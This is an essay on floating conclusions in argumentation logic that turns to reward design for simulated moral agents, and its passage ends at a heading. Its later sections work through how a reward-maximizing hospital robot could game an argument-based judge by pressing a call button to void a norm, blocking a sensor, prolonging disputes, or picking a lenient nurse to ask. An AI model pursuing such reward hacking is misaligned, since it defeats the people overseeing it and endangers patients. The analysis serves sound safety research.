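The dispute about floating conclusions began with inheritance networks, which represent defaults such as "Quakers are normally pacifists". In 1987 Horty, Thomason and Touretzky presented a method that built one set of acceptable arguments without first finding several extensions. Horty recalls that Matthew Ginsberg raised a counterexample in the question session. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers tend to be doves and Republicans tend to be hawks. Nobody is both a hawk and a dove, but hawks and doves are all politically extreme. A single set of arguments can't consistently include both lines of reasoning, and choosing one would be arbitrary. A set with neither doesn't support the conclusion that Nixon was politically extreme, which Ginsberg thought obviously followed.

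David Makinson and Karl Schlechta coined the term "floating conclusions" in 1991. They argued that any theory that defines skeptical conclusions through a single set of accepted arguments must be wrong, because a claim is acceptable if every extension supports it, even through different arguments. Lynn Stein argued in 1992 that such a theory must either accept one of the competing arguments, which is not in every extension, or reject them all and lose a conclusion that every extension supports.

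*On Principles and Problems of Defeasible Inheritance* (Schlechta and Makinson, 1992) reports a stronger result about directly skeptical methods, which give each argument a status, such as valid or invalid, and work out later statuses from earlier ones. Under weak assumptions, no such method with a fixed, finite number of statuses can always match the intersection of the extensions. The theorem concerns inheritance networks, but attack graphs show why it is plausible. In the four-argument graph, a and b are both undecided under grounded semantics. Suppose instead that a and b do not attack each other, and that each is in mutual attack with a separate opponent, a′ and b′. They are again undecided, but one of the four preferred extensions is {a′, b′, c}, which omits d. So d is in every preferred extension of the first graph but not of the second. A method that records only that c has two undecided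 attackers can't distinguish the graphs, because it would also have to record which choices go together.

Schlechta and Makinson note that finding the intersection of the extensions is NP-hard, so a designer who wants to accept floating conclusions has to give up the speed of grounded semantics. *Interdefinability of defeasible logic and logic programming under the well-founded semantics* (2011) finds the same division in logic programming, where directly skeptical formalisms exclude floating conclusions, while those that intersect several models allow them.

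### The yacht

Horty accepted that his method missed floating conclusions but denied that this was a mistake. In his main example, the narrator's parents have half a million dollars each and are both certain to die within a month. The narrator wants to buy a yacht, which someone else will buy within the month unless the narrator reserves it now with a large deposit. The balance is due in six weeks. The narrator can pay it only by inheriting at least half a million dollars, and will otherwise lose the deposit.

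The narrator's brother and sister are both extremely reliable and have talked to their parents about the wills. The brother writes that he will inherit Father's money and the narrator will inherit Mother's. The sister writes that she will inherit Mother's money and the narrator will inherit Father's. Both conclude that the narrator will inherit money. Nobody can check, because the wills are sealed, the siblings are trekking in the Andes and the parents are in a coma.

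There are two extensions, one for each letter, and the narrator inherits half a million dollars in both. Under conclusion-level skepticism, the narrator should therefore pay the deposit. Under argument-level skepticism, the narrator can accept only that the siblings wrote the letters, and so should keep the money. Horty favours keeping it, as did most of the people he presented the case to, though he did no formal survey. At least one sibling is wrong, so both might be. Father may leave everything to the brother and Mother everything to the sister, leaving the narrator with nothing.

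Horty then asks what happens if the brother's letter arrives first. The narrator has good reason to rely on it, since nearly everything people know comes from sources that could be wrong. If the sister's letter ought then to reduce the narrator's confidence, a floating conclusion is less secure than one with a common argument behind it. Horty claims to need only this difference, which lets a skeptic coherently reject floating conclusions while accepting those that a common argument supports.

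A small probability model, which is not Horty's, suggests that the sister's letter need not reduce confidence in an inheritance. Suppose all four combinations of wills are equally likely at the start, and each sibling independently describes both wills correctly with probability 0.9. A mistaken sibling is equally likely to give any of the three wrong descriptions. The chance of an inheritance is 96.7% after the brother's letter and rises to 98.2% after the sister's, because both letters are evidence against the narrator getting nothing.

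The result is very different if the siblings' mistakes have a common cause. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the parents misled both siblings, in which case the letters are random and unrelated to the wills. Otherwise, both letters are correct. The brother's letter alone raises the chance of an inheritance from 75% to 97.5%. The sister's letter contradicts it, which can only happen if the parents misled them both, so the chance returns to 75%. Horty's intuition therefore seems right when a conflict exposes a shared source of error and wrong when the errors are independent, even though the attack graph is the same in both cases.

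Horty argues that accepting any floating conclusion, not just the one in the example, resembles the classical inference from "B or C", "B implies A" and "C implies A" to A. That inference needs the premise that B or C is true. For a floating conclusion, the corresponding premise is that one of the extensions is correct, and Horty sees no reason why a skeptic has to believe that.

Horty also answers two objections. The first is that each letter should be split into two statements, one about each parent. This gives four extensions, including one in which the narrator inherits nothing, so the troublesome conclusion no longer floats. Horty calls this "wishful formalization", because the logician is adjusting the input to get the desired output. The second objection is that the answer depends on the stakes, since many people would risk a deposit of one dollar. Horty finds this intriguing, but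 says it would require logics that grade conclusions by how well supported they are, instead of only accepting or rejecting them.

### Prakken's reply

In *Intuitions and the Modelling of Defeasible Reasoning* (2002), Prakken argues that the yacht example contains information that the formal version leaves out. Readers assume that people usually tell the truth about their intentions, but that this assumption fails once someone has told different people conflicting things. If the formal version includes both assumptions, some extensions contain no inheritance from either parent, so the conclusion no longer floats and there is no counterexample. One case with true premises and a false conclusion refutes a form of inference in ordinary logic, but not in default reasoning, where extra information is supposed to be able to defeat conclusions.

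Prakken proposes an explicit rule that a contradiction between witnesses is a reason not to rely on either. If John says that the suspect stabbed the victim and Bob says that the suspect shot the victim, neither account supports the claim that the suspect killed the victim. No such rule applies to Brygt Rykkje, who has a Norwegian name but was born in Holland. The generalizations about names and birthplaces conflict about his nationality, but the conflict doesn't make either of them less reliable. Whether he is Norwegian or Dutch, he probably likes ice skating. Prakken thinks a logic should allow this conclusion, but grounded semantics cannot.

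Prakken also raises a problem that Makinson and Schlechta had found in Horty's method, which they called zombie paths. Dixon is a Quaker, so probably a pacifist, so probably has no gun. Dixon is also a Republican, so probably not a pacifist. And Dixon lives in Chicago, where people tend to have guns, though this default is weaker than the one about pacifists. Horty's method discards the pacifist argument as soon as the Republican one conflicts with it. Nothing then opposes the Chicago argument, so the method too readily accepts that Dixon has a gun. Grounded semantics avoids this because the undecided pacifist argument still blocks the Chicago one. A designer can therefore reject floating conclusions without discarding disputed objections.

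Prakken's reply works for the yacht, but a designer who looks for a hidden assumption only when the result seems wrong could be accused of wishful formalization. Prakken accepts that the method needs general criteria. In *On Floating Conclusions*, Schuster, Broersen and Prakken (2023) looked for such criteria by testing five hypotheses on ten examples. After informally asking people, most of them academics, they judged that people should accept the floating conclusion in four examples and reject it in six.

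The hidden-assumption hypothesis did not explain the difference between the cases of Mary and Carol, who each work in one city and have a spouse living in another. Mary's cities are Toronto and Vancouver, so she presumably lives in one or the other. Carol's are College Park and Alexandria, and she may well live between them, in Washington. The defaults are the same in both cases, so it is unclear why only one should have a hidden assumption.

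Two examples count against another hypothesis, that conflicting beliefs cancel out while conflicting desires do not. This hypothesis would have made moral cases easy, because it suggests that floating conclusions about what ought to happen are safe. But the ice-skating conclusion is acceptable although it rests entirely on beliefs, and Carol might still settle in Washington even if she *wanted* to live in each of the two cities.

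Schuster and colleagues conclude that one should accept a floating conclusion by default, with at least two exceptions. The first is when a compromise between the conflicting claims is plausible and the conclusion does not follow from it. This covers Carol, and also Nixon, since a Quaker Republican may hold moderate views. The second is when the conflict discredits the sources, as with the yacht and the murder witnesses. In both exceptions, the conflicting claims may all be false. By 2011, Horty had moved towards a similar position, allowing that floating conclusions might be acceptable in general but blocked by features of cases like the yacht. The remaining dispute is mostly about how to recognize the exceptions, which a program can't do if it is given only the attacks between arguments.

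### When a moral floating conclusion deserves a penalty

Suppose a hospital robot tricks a patient into joining a painful drug trial that has no medical value. One critic argues that this is wrong because only suffering matters morally, and the trial causes suffering for nothing. Another argues that it is wrong because only consent matters, and the patient did not give it. Each critic rejects the other's moral principle, so their arguments attack each other, but neither critic disputes that the patient suffered or that the robot lied. Argument-level skepticism gives the robot no penalty, merely because the critics disagree about why it acted wrongly.

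That seems clearly mistaken. The obvious compromise, that suffering and consent both matter, also implies that the robot acted wrongly. The disagreement doesn't cast doubt on the facts either. The theories' agreement is weaker evidence if philosophers designed both to fit the same intuitions about such cases, but this is a reason to be less confident in the verdict, not to ignore it.

A compromise can also undermine a shared condemnation. Suppose the smart home tells only a counsellor at the teenager's school. The parents object that nobody outside the family should know, and the legal objection is that the home should have told the police. Both extensions then imply that the home acted wrongly. Yet someone who gives weight to both privacy and law enforcement might think telling the counsellor was the best option. Conclusion-level skepticism would still penalize that choice, and could train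 the home to avoid compromises that the two sides reject for opposite reasons.

The case for a penalty is weakest when each side contradicts a factual premise the other needs. Suppose a nurse reports that at noon the robot left a patient alone on the second floor, and a porter reports that at noon it ignored a call for help on the fourth. Both reports imply that the robot neglected a patient, but it can't have been on both floors. If both are wrong, it may have been fetching linen as instructed. Following Prakken, the designer can add an unattacked argument that the contradiction makes both reports unreliable. This argument attacks them both, so all three semantics reject them and the robot gets no penalty. That may be too lenient if the witnesses' errors are independent, for example if one confused the floors. The designer would do better to check the robot's location log than to rely on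 either rule.

Without the added argument, the two reports have the same attack graph as the two objections to the drug trial. To reward the two cases differently, the designer has to record whether the sides disagree about values or about facts, and whether a compromise would support the same verdict.

Legal systems differ on whether to punish someone based on a floating conclusion. Schuster and colleagues describe a man stopped by police with stolen jewelry in his car. Either he stole it or, as he says, he bought it, and buying stolen goods is also a crime. German courts can convict him of whichever crime has the lesser penalty. Dutch courts can't convict him without evidence of which crime he committed.

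A designer could copy the German approach by applying the smallest penalty that any extension supports. If neglecting a patient carries a penalty of 3 in one extension and 1 in the other, the robot loses 1. This gives the robot its best score across the extensions, so the rule is lenient about the size of the penalty but still penalizes an act that every extension condemns. It also penalizes a robot that did nothing wrong, because the penalty is still positive when both reports are false.

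## What a reward-maximizing policy would learn under each rule

A learner that can change which arguments are active can change its own reward. Suppose the hospital robot is again bound by N, the norm against entering a patient's private room. The robot gains 6 points for the time it saves on a delivery by taking a shortcut through the room, but loses 10 points for entering if the judge accepts N. Before entering, it can take an action that activates another argument and reduces its reward by 1 point.

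| Behaviour | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 |
| Enter while the judge accepts N | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Activate an argument that disables N, then enter | 6 − 1 = 5 |

The best policy is to disable N and then enter, whenever the robot can. This incentive and most of those below come from arithmetic on small models rather than measurements of trained agents, although Alcaraz has observed a related behaviour, norm avoidance, in simulations.

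A larger penalty does not deter the robot if disabling N is certain to work. With a penalty of 1,000, entering openly would be worth −994, but disabling N first would still be worth 5. The robot is deterred only if it loses more points by activating the argument than the 6 it gains. Now suppose the attempt to disable N works with probability $q$. If the robot can see whether it worked before deciding to enter, the attempt is worth $6q - 1$, which is positive whenever $q$ is above 1/6. If the robot has to enter without knowing, the plan is worth $5 - 10(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ is above 1/2. A larger penalty does deter the robot in this second case, because with a penalty of 1,000 it would need to be 99.5% sure that the attempt had worked.

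Short-sightedness can also deter the robot from the plan. The penalty of 1 comes one step before the gain of 6, so the plan is worth $-1 + 6\gamma$, which is negative when the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1/6. But a robot that short-sighted would be useless for most deliveries.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), a review of unintended solutions, says that reward hacking often means the agent has optimized the objective exactly as its designers specified it. The review distinguishes flawed reward rules from environments that leave too much open, but describes the boundary as fuzzy. The robot's case could be either one, because the designer could change the rule for accepting N or stop the robot from producing arguments.

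The arithmetic shows which behaviour the reward favours, but a real learner may not find it. *NormGym* (2026) tests whether agents learn norms they haven't been told. Without penalties, its two deep Q-learning agents completed the task in 100% and 98.3% of runs on a familiar layout, but succeeded at both the task and the norm in only 6.7% and 8.7%. Penalties for violations and collisions cut task success to 10.7% and 16.0%, and raised joint success only to 8.0% and 12.7%.

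### Which arguments disable the norm

The robot might try five kinds of argument:

- *An unanswered exception.* The robot presses the patient's call button, which activates "the patient has called for help". This attacks N, and nothing attacks it.
- *A mutual attacker.* The robot sets off late, which activates "the medicine on board is urgent". This argument and N attack each other, because the hospital has not ranked them.
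- *A self-attacker aimed at N.* The robot gets the patient to say "Ignore everything I tell you", which activates the argument T from the earlier example. T attacks both itself and N.
- *An unrelated self-attacker.* The robot gets a visitor to say the same about visitors' instructions. The resulting argument V attacks only itself.
- *A conflict between N's defenders.* In this case N already has an attacker, *c*: "the room is due for cleaning, so staff may enter". Argument *a*, "the patient is asleep, so cleaning must wait", defeats *c*. The robot books a physiotherapy session, which activates *b*: "the patient is exercising, so cleaning must wait". Both *a* and *b* attack *c*, and they attack each other because nobody exercises while asleep.

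The table shows which of these remove the penalty. For stable semantics, the judge is assumed to accept no argument when no extension exists, so the penalty is 0 in that case.

| Rule | Unanswered exception | Mutual attacker | Self-attacker aimed at N | Unrelated self-attacker | Conflict between defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Preferred, skeptical | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
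| Preferred, credulous | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Stable, skeptical | yes | yes | yes, by default | yes, by default | no |
| Stable, credulous | yes | no | yes, by default | yes, by default | no |
| CF2, skeptical | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| CF2, credulous | yes | no | no | no | no |

The **unanswered exception** works under every rule, because every extension contains it and excludes N. No semantics can prevent this, since the attack graph is the same whether the patient or the robot pressed the button.

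The **mutual attacker** leaves N undecided under grounded semantics and in only one of two extensions under the others, so N fails the skeptical test and passes the credulous one. In *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2014) classify the effects of adding an argument. They would call this change "destructive" under grounded semantics, because only the empty extension remains, and "questioning" under preferred semantics, because the number of extensions increases. They suggest that arguers could use such results to choose what to say in a debate. A learner could reach the same choices by trial and error.

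The **self-attacker aimed at N** works as it did in the earlier example with T. Only CF2 keeps N in force, so the robot wastes its point under that rule.

The **unrelated self-attacker** matters only under stable semantics. The other rules satisfy directionality, which Cramer and van der Torre (2019), in *SCF2*, explain through ordinary debate, where people reconsider an opinion only if a new argument attacks something they had already considered. Formally, if no outside argument attacks a set U, then evaluating U alone gives the same result as evaluating the whole graph and keeping only the part in U. In the robot's case U is {N}, so V cannot affect it. *Rediscovering Argumentation Principles Utilizing Collective Attacks* (2022) shows that grounded and preferred semantics keep this property even when several arguments can attack jointly. Cayrol and colleagues treat an added argument with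 no attacks to or from the others as trivial because it joins every extension. Their definition excludes new arguments that attack themselves, the only kind that may not join every extension.

The **conflict between defenders** has the same four-argument graph as the floating conclusion about telling a responsible adult, with N in place of *d*. N therefore fails the skeptical test only under grounded semantics and passes it under CF2, preferred and stable semantics. If *b* attacked *a* but not *c*, one extension would contain *b* and *c*, and N would fail the test under all the rules.

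The results for stable semantics depend on the default used when no stable extension exists. If that default instead makes every norm binding, neither self-attacking argument helps the robot, but entering to answer a real call for help also earns −4. Falling back on semi-stable semantics would stop the unrelated self-attacking argument from helping the robot, but would not stop T.

### Less obvious ways to disable it

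CF2 is sometimes less strict than preferred semantics, although the table suggests otherwise. Take a ring of six arguments, $r_1$ to $r_6$, in which each attacks the next. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ both attack *c*, and let *c* attack N. One preferred extension contains $r_1$ and the other contains $r_2$, so N is in both. CF2 adds the extension {$r_3$, $r_6$, *c*}, which excludes N. A robot that could activate such a ring would escape the penalty under skeptical CF2, but not under skeptical preferred semantics. *The Equational Approach to CF2 Semantics* objects more generally that CF2 is "an overkill" for breaking loops, because it also changes the results for cycles that the older semantics handle well.

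An argument can also remove the norm N even if the argument is itself rejected. Suppose a nurse has seen the patient inside the room and argues, "the patient may need help" (X). X and N attack each other, so N is still accepted under credulous preferred acceptance. The robot then switches off the bed sensor, which activates Z, "the room is empty". Z attacks N, and X defeats Z because the nurse saw the patient. The only preferred extension is now {X}. N needs X to defend it against Z but conflicts with X, so N is no longer accepted and the robot may enter. A designer checking the result would see that the judge had correctly rejected Z, and might not notice that Z had removed the norm. Under CF2, {X}, {N} and {Z} are all extensions, so N is still credulously accepted.

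Cramer and van der Torre rule this out with the principle that deleting an argument that every extension attacks should not change the extensions. Of the nine common semantics they consider, only grounded, complete and naive semantics, which accepts each maximal conflict-free set, satisfy it. A variant of CF2 that first deletes all self-attacking arguments also satisfies it. Grounded semantics satisfies this principle but fails four of the five in the table, so satisfying one such principle is little indication of how easily a learner could escape a penalty.

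Similar problems arise among people who argue in their own interest. *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* (Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé, 2009) studies arguers who may hide or invent arguments. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody gains from doing either. Grounded semantics is strategy-proof for arguers who care about a particular argument, as the robot cares about N, only under certain conditions, which the paper characterizes. Here, a mutual attacker that the robot can activate at will is enough to break strategy-proofness.

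### Credit for accepted justifications

The result reverses when an accepted argument earns credit. Suppose entering the room deducts 4 points for time and effort, activating a justification J deducts 1 point, and entering earns 10 points if the judge accepts J. Staying out is then worth 0, entering without an accepted justification is worth −4, and activating J and then entering is worth 5 if the judge accepts J.

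If nothing attacks J, every rule grants the credit. If J and an objection attack each other, only credulous acceptance grants it, so the strict and lenient rules are reversed, as they were when the penalty depended on an excuse. The same reversal occurs between preferred semantics and CF2 when a self-attacking objection targets J, because preferred semantics withholds the credit and CF2 grants it.

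The safer default under stable semantics also depends on whether accepted arguments bring penalties or credit. If the system accepts nothing when there is no stable extension, the robot escapes penalties but earns no credit. If the system accepts everything, the penalties stay in place, but the robot could earn credit from a thoroughly refuted justification by activating one unrelated argument that attacks itself. Neither default is therefore safe in a system with both penalties and credit.

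The robot also learns to handle objections differently under the two rules. Suppose an objection O defeats J. Under credulous acceptance, the robot gains by activating any argument K that is in mutual attack with O. The preferred extensions are then {O} and {K, J}, and the second is enough for the credit. Under skeptical acceptance, J must be in every preferred extension, so activating K is not enough. The robot instead gains by keeping O from becoming active, possibly by dishonest means. If O depends on a sensor reading, for example, the robot could block the sensor.

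### Rewards for staying in dispute

A neutral value of 1/2 looks small, but a learner can collect it at every step of a dispute. With a discount factor of 0.99, an endless dispute is worth

$$\frac12\left(1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{1/2}{1 - 0.99} = 50$$

Suppose the robot could settle the dispute by fetching a nurse, which would finish the task and earn a final reward of 10. It would earn more total reward by never fetching the nurse.

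Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns from an expert's example, call this survival bias. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) considers an ideal judge that rewards only the actions an expert would take. Even then, a learner with a discount factor close to 1 may keep repeating a rewarded action instead of finishing the task. Negative rewards have the opposite effect. *DERAIL* (2020) includes two test environments with three states each, where an agent can keep moving between two states or end the run early. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other, so an algorithm biased towards ending early does well in the second and badly in the first. Subtracting 1/2 from every moral score would therefore remove the reward for disputes, but a robot that met an accepted objection at every step would then gain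 by ending its run.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov et al., 2018) proposes giving the state after the end of a run its own reward. If that state also earned 1/2 per step, finishing with a reward of $r$ would be worth $r + 49.5$, and the robot would finish whenever $r$ was above 1/2. In the paper's experiments, learning that state's value step by step was much more stable than adding it with a formula.

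In a task that never ends, only the differences between rewards matter. If the robot's conduct earns 1/2 per step while it is in dispute and 0 once the judge accepts an objection, keeping the dispute open is worth up to 50 points. Suppose an investigation would vindicate the conduct with probability $p$, after which it would earn 1 per step. A robot that would continue the conduct even if the objection were accepted would gain from the investigation only if $p$ exceeded 1/2. A robot that could switch to other conduct earning $v$ per step would gain if $p + (1-p)v$ exceeded 1/2. Having an acceptable alternative therefore makes a learner more willing to allow an investigation that might find its conduct wrong.

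An experiment provides evidence for this kind of avoidance, though not with attack graphs. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) trained Q-learning agents in a small grid. An agent could collect money, worth 10 if its correct career was banking, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its correct career was medicine. Each step reduced its reward by 0.1. The agent could ask a parent which career was correct, and until it asked, its reward was the average of the rewards for the two careers. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to take the money without asking. Its total reward was 4.9 using the average, but −0.1 using the reward for medicine.

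### Choosing among extensions at every step

The rules for combining several extensions also teach different conduct. Suppose a robot faces the doctor's choice between two patients who need the same dose. X and Y each support treating one patient and count against the other options. The robot can also waste the dose, or stay away from the ward, where neither argument is active. With the simple judgment function, the rewards are:

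| Rule | Treat the first | Treat the second | Waste the dose | Stay away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersect, then score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Worst score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Best score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Mean score | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

**Worst-case scoring** gives no guidance once the robot is on the ward, because all three options there earn 0. Any small task reward then determines what the robot does, so it might waste the dose to save a walk. The rule does give the robot a strong reason to avoid getting into this situation. This could usefully teach it not to promise the same dose to two people, but it could also teach it not to look for patients who have fallen, since finding one may start a dispute. The rule also gives a veto to anyone who can activate a mutual attacker, because one hostile extension is enough to lower the score.

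**Best-case scoring** gets the robot to treat someone if it has only one decision to make. Over several steps, the robot can justify each move with a different extension. Suppose the judge scores every trip with the dose. Extension X supports carrying it towards the first patient and extension Y supports carrying it back towards the second, so each trip earns 1. Going back and forth forever is worth 100, while treating a patient earns 1 and ends the run. The robot would never treat anybody, although under each extension one of the patients should get the drug.

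**Drawing an extension at random** for each reward trains the learner towards mean scoring, because Q-learning averages over chance variation in the reward. In the problem with the private room, a mutual attacker puts N in one of two extensions. The expected penalty is 5, and the robot gets 6 − 1 − 5 = 0, the same as for staying out. But it can do better with more excuses. If it activates $k$ excuses that conflict with N and with one another, there are $k + 1$ extensions, and only one contains N. The expected total is

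$$6 - k - \frac{10}{k+1}$$

The robot's reward is 0 for one excuse, about 0.67 for two and 0.5 for three, so it would learn to offer two incompatible excuses. If extra excuses didn't reduce its reward, it would offer as many as possible and keep nearly all of the 6 points.

A language model that writes its own arguments can produce excuses with little effort. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) describes a system in which one model writes arguments for and against a claim, a second model scores them, and a semantics turns the scores into a strength for the claim. The training reward compares that strength with the correct label, so adding arguments helps only if it leads to the right verdict, but a designer who trains on moral disputes usually has no such label.

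Random scoring also depends on the robot not seeing the draw. If the robot can see which extension applies before it acts, it can activate one mutual attacker and wait for a step when the draw leaves N out. With even odds and a discount factor of 0.99, it still gets almost all of the 5 points after waiting.

Training on random rewards is different from choosing actions at random. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) consider an agent that is unsure which moral theory is correct and picks one at random to choose each action. In one example, three actions score 0, 99 and 100 under the first theory and 100, 99 and 0 under the second. This agent never takes the middle action, although it is nearly the best under both theories. An agent that maximizes the average reward does take it if the theories have equal weight. They also describe a "doomsday button"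 that the agent would press only under a very improbable theory. If that theory has a 0.1% chance of being picked at each step, the agent has about a 63% chance of pressing the button within 1,000 steps.

### Fixing one extension for a whole run

A designer can stop the robot from switching justifications by using the same extension E for every step of a run. If $r_E$ is the reward under E, then

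$$\max_E \sum_t \gamma^t r_E(s_t,a_t) \;\le\; \sum_t \gamma^t \max_E r_E(s_t,a_t)$$

The right-hand side is ordinary best-case scoring, which picks the best extension separately at each step, while the left-hand side uses the single extension that is best for the whole run. For the robot carrying the dose, this cuts the value of going back and forth from 100 to about 50, since only every second trip now earns a point. That is still far more than the 1 point for treating a patient, so the designer would also have to stop rewarding repeated trips, perhaps by scoring only the final result.

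Using the same extension in every state is difficult when different arguments are active in different states, because an extension of one state's graph may not be an extension of another's. Using the same ranking of values is easier, since it can apply to every graph, but it doesn't break ties between arguments that promote the same value. The learner also needs to be given the extension or ranking being used. Otherwise the same state and action could earn different rewards for reasons it can't observe.

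Someone also has to choose the extension, and if the robot does, it will pick the most lenient one. *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* (Pan, Larson and Rahwan, 2010) shows that, in general, no unbiased rule for selecting among preferred extensions is strategy-proof, or immune to manipulation by the arguers. A designer may therefore have to favour some arguments openly to remove the incentive to manufacture others.

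Drawing one extension at random before deployment would avoid repeated chances to press the doomsday button. Ecoffet and Lehman doubt that this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw. Changing the probabilities later would also seem to require another draw.

### Arguments the robot cannot influence

A more direct remedy is to judge the robot only by arguments it could not have activated or deactivated. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover the correct reward but can't change it. They call a process *riggable* if the agent's actions can shift the reward function in expectation. In one of their examples, asking the mother leads to the banking reward of 10 and asking the father leads to the medical reward of 1. If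 the agent loses an extra point for asking the mother, whichever career is correct, it still asks her because 9 is more than 1, much as the robot gives up 1 point to disable N.

Keeping the average fixed isn't enough. Armstrong and colleagues describe a chess player who is assigned a side by coin toss and is normally rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the player can reverse the reward. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 1/2 either way, but the player reverses the reward because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Similarly, a robot might leave N in force on half of all days but arrange for it to lapse on days with urgent deliveries.

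One proposal is to make any learning process uninfluenceable by using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. For the robot, the judge would ask which arguments would be active if the robot had gone about its usual round. The call button would then not help, because the patient would not have pressed it. In the grid experiment, an agent trained this way went straight for the money when the mother would have said "banker", and earned 9.9. The ordinary agent walked to her first for an answer that was already settled, and earned 9.5.

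This method needs a reliable way to work out what would have happened, which is hard outside a small grid. It can also ignore exceptions that ought to count. If the robot knocks and the patient says "come in", the robot caused the invitation, but the invitation is still a good reason to enter. The designer could include knocking in the default policy, but would then need to anticipate every other legitimate way of asking for permission. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Giving the reward more protection from the robot therefore also makes it harder for anyone to correct later.

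### A separate signal for undecided cases

The judge could report that N is undecided instead of treating N as if it did not apply. The designer could then subtract a penalty $u$ from the reward for entering in an undecided case. If the dispute arose by itself, entering yields $6 - u$. If the robot gave up 1 unit of reward to create the dispute, entering yields $5 - u$. A penalty between 5 and 6 leaves the robot a reason to use the shortcut during an existing dispute, but no reason to start one.

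That range is exactly as wide as the amount of reward the robot gives up to activate an argument. If the robot can create disputes without giving up any reward, no charge separates the two cases. The designer also has to know how much the shortcut is worth, which changes from one delivery to the next. Setting the charge too high teaches the robot to avoid disputes, as worst-case scoring does. Recording the signal without a charge would help the designer find errors in the graph but leave the robot's incentives unchanged.

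The signal also misses the unanswered exception, because the judge rejects N outright when the robot presses the call button, and nothing is left undecided. The false claim that the room is empty has the same effect, since it removes N from the only preferred extension.

### Deferral to people

The robot could instead stop and ask a member of staff whenever N is undecided. Staff may know things that the graph lacks, such as whether the urgent medicine is really urgent. But asking takes up their time and does not remove the incentive to create disputes. Suppose staff let the robot in with probability $p$ and it loses 1 point for asking. Creating a dispute and then asking has an expected reward of $6p - 2$, which is positive if staff agree more than a third of the time.

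The robot may also learn whom to ask. In another version of the experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, each parent was equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, and the mother's answer was correct. The agent learned to ask the father because he was closer. It credited itself with an average of 5.2 but earned only 2.45 by the mother's standard, while an agent that always asked her earned 5.0. The hospital could name the person to ask in advance, so that the robot can't choose. It would also have to control when the robot asks, or the robot could wait for a shift with a more lenient nurse.

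## Simulated agents trained on rewards computed from arguments

Two lines of research have trained simulated agents on signals computed from attack graphs, AJAR in a smart grid and π-NoCCHIO with a taxi. Agents in both learned from these signals, and in one experiment the taxi learned to wait for an exception that allowed it to speed. However, the taxi's graphs have no cycles, so its results can't be used to favour one semantics over another.

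### Sharing energy on a smart grid

In the AJAR experiments, each learner represents an energy user, such as a household or a school, on a small shared grid. Chaput (2022) explains in *Multi-agent learning of ethical behaviours, combining symbolic reasoning and numeric learning* that each learner observes its own storage, comfort and payoff, along with facts about the whole grid such as the hour, the available energy and the amount wasted. At each step, it chooses how much energy to consume from the grid, consume from storage, store, give away, buy and sell.

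Because these quantities are continuous, a plain table of Q-values would need infinitely many entries. Chaput's doctoral thesis, *Learning behaviours aligned with moral values in a multi-agent system* (2022), therefore uses algorithms that group similar situations and similar actions before filling in the table. Its closing chapter, *Synthesis, discussion, and perspectives*, reports that when ordinary formulas supplied the rewards, these algorithms learned better than DDPG and MADDPG, two established algorithms. Learning became harder as the number of agents grew, but results were still satisfactory with 50 agents.

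Chaput then replaced the formulas with symbolic judges of two kinds. AJAR's judges use attack graphs, while those of a sister system, LAJIMA, apply logical rules. The agents could still learn from either, although Chaput says the results could have been better, especially with LAJIMA. AJAR's reward had a better gradient, so the agents got more information about whether they were improving. But LAJIMA's designers had fixed the number of positive or negative judgments at six, one for each quantity in the action, whereas an AJAR judge can have any number of arguments. The better gradient therefore isn't evidence that arguments make better judges than rules do, and Chaput sees no theoretical difference in what the two formalisms can express. AJAR also has an extra setting to tune, the judgment function.

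ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.affordability* defines 13 arguments and 15 attacks, and ethicsai's *Source code for smartgrid.rewards.argumentation.supply_security* defines 14 arguments and 13 attacks. Neither graph has a cycle, and no chain of attacks in either is longer than three. All the semantics therefore give the same reward in every state for these two of the simulator's four moral values. The choice of semantics can matter only in the graphs for environmental sustainability or inclusiveness, if it matters at all.

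Suppose the affordability judge is assessing a household that has a comfort level of 95%, has lost money, and has bought energy equal to 40% of its need. Two objections are active, one to buying more than 10% of its need and one to buying more than 30%. Comfort above 91% defeats only the first. The judge also has a built-in argument in the household's favour that is always active, so it accepts one argument for the household and one against, and the simple formula gives a reward of 1/2. At 98% comfort, a further argument defeats both objections and the reward rises to 1. If the household had also consumed 15% more than it needed, this overconsumption would defeat the argument from 98% comfort and count as an objection itself, so the reward would be 1/3.

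With the simple formula, the same graph can give an uncomfortable household the same reward as a comfortable one. Suppose a household buys nothing, loses no money and has a comfort level of only 50%. The argument "comfort less than 90%" defeats two of the three arguments in the household's favour, but the built-in one survives and no objection is active, so the reward is still 1. A household with 99% comfort and the same purchases also gets 1. The "diff" formula would give them 1/3 and 1. The supply-security judge gives the uncomfortable household 0, which partly makes up for the problem when the program averages the scores. In this case, the choice of judgment function affects what the agents learn, but the choice of semantics cannot.

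Chaput argues that attack graphs make reward hacking easier to repair, because a designer who notices an unwanted behaviour can add an argument against it. This seems right for behaviour that someone has noticed. The experiments were a proof of concept in which the designers wrote all the values and rules themselves. Chaput thinks field experiments are still needed to find out whether people consider the agents' decisions correct. A follow-up project led by SyCoSMA, a research team in Lyon, combines abstract argumentation with reinforcement learning and runs until the end of 2027.

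### The taxi that waited for evening

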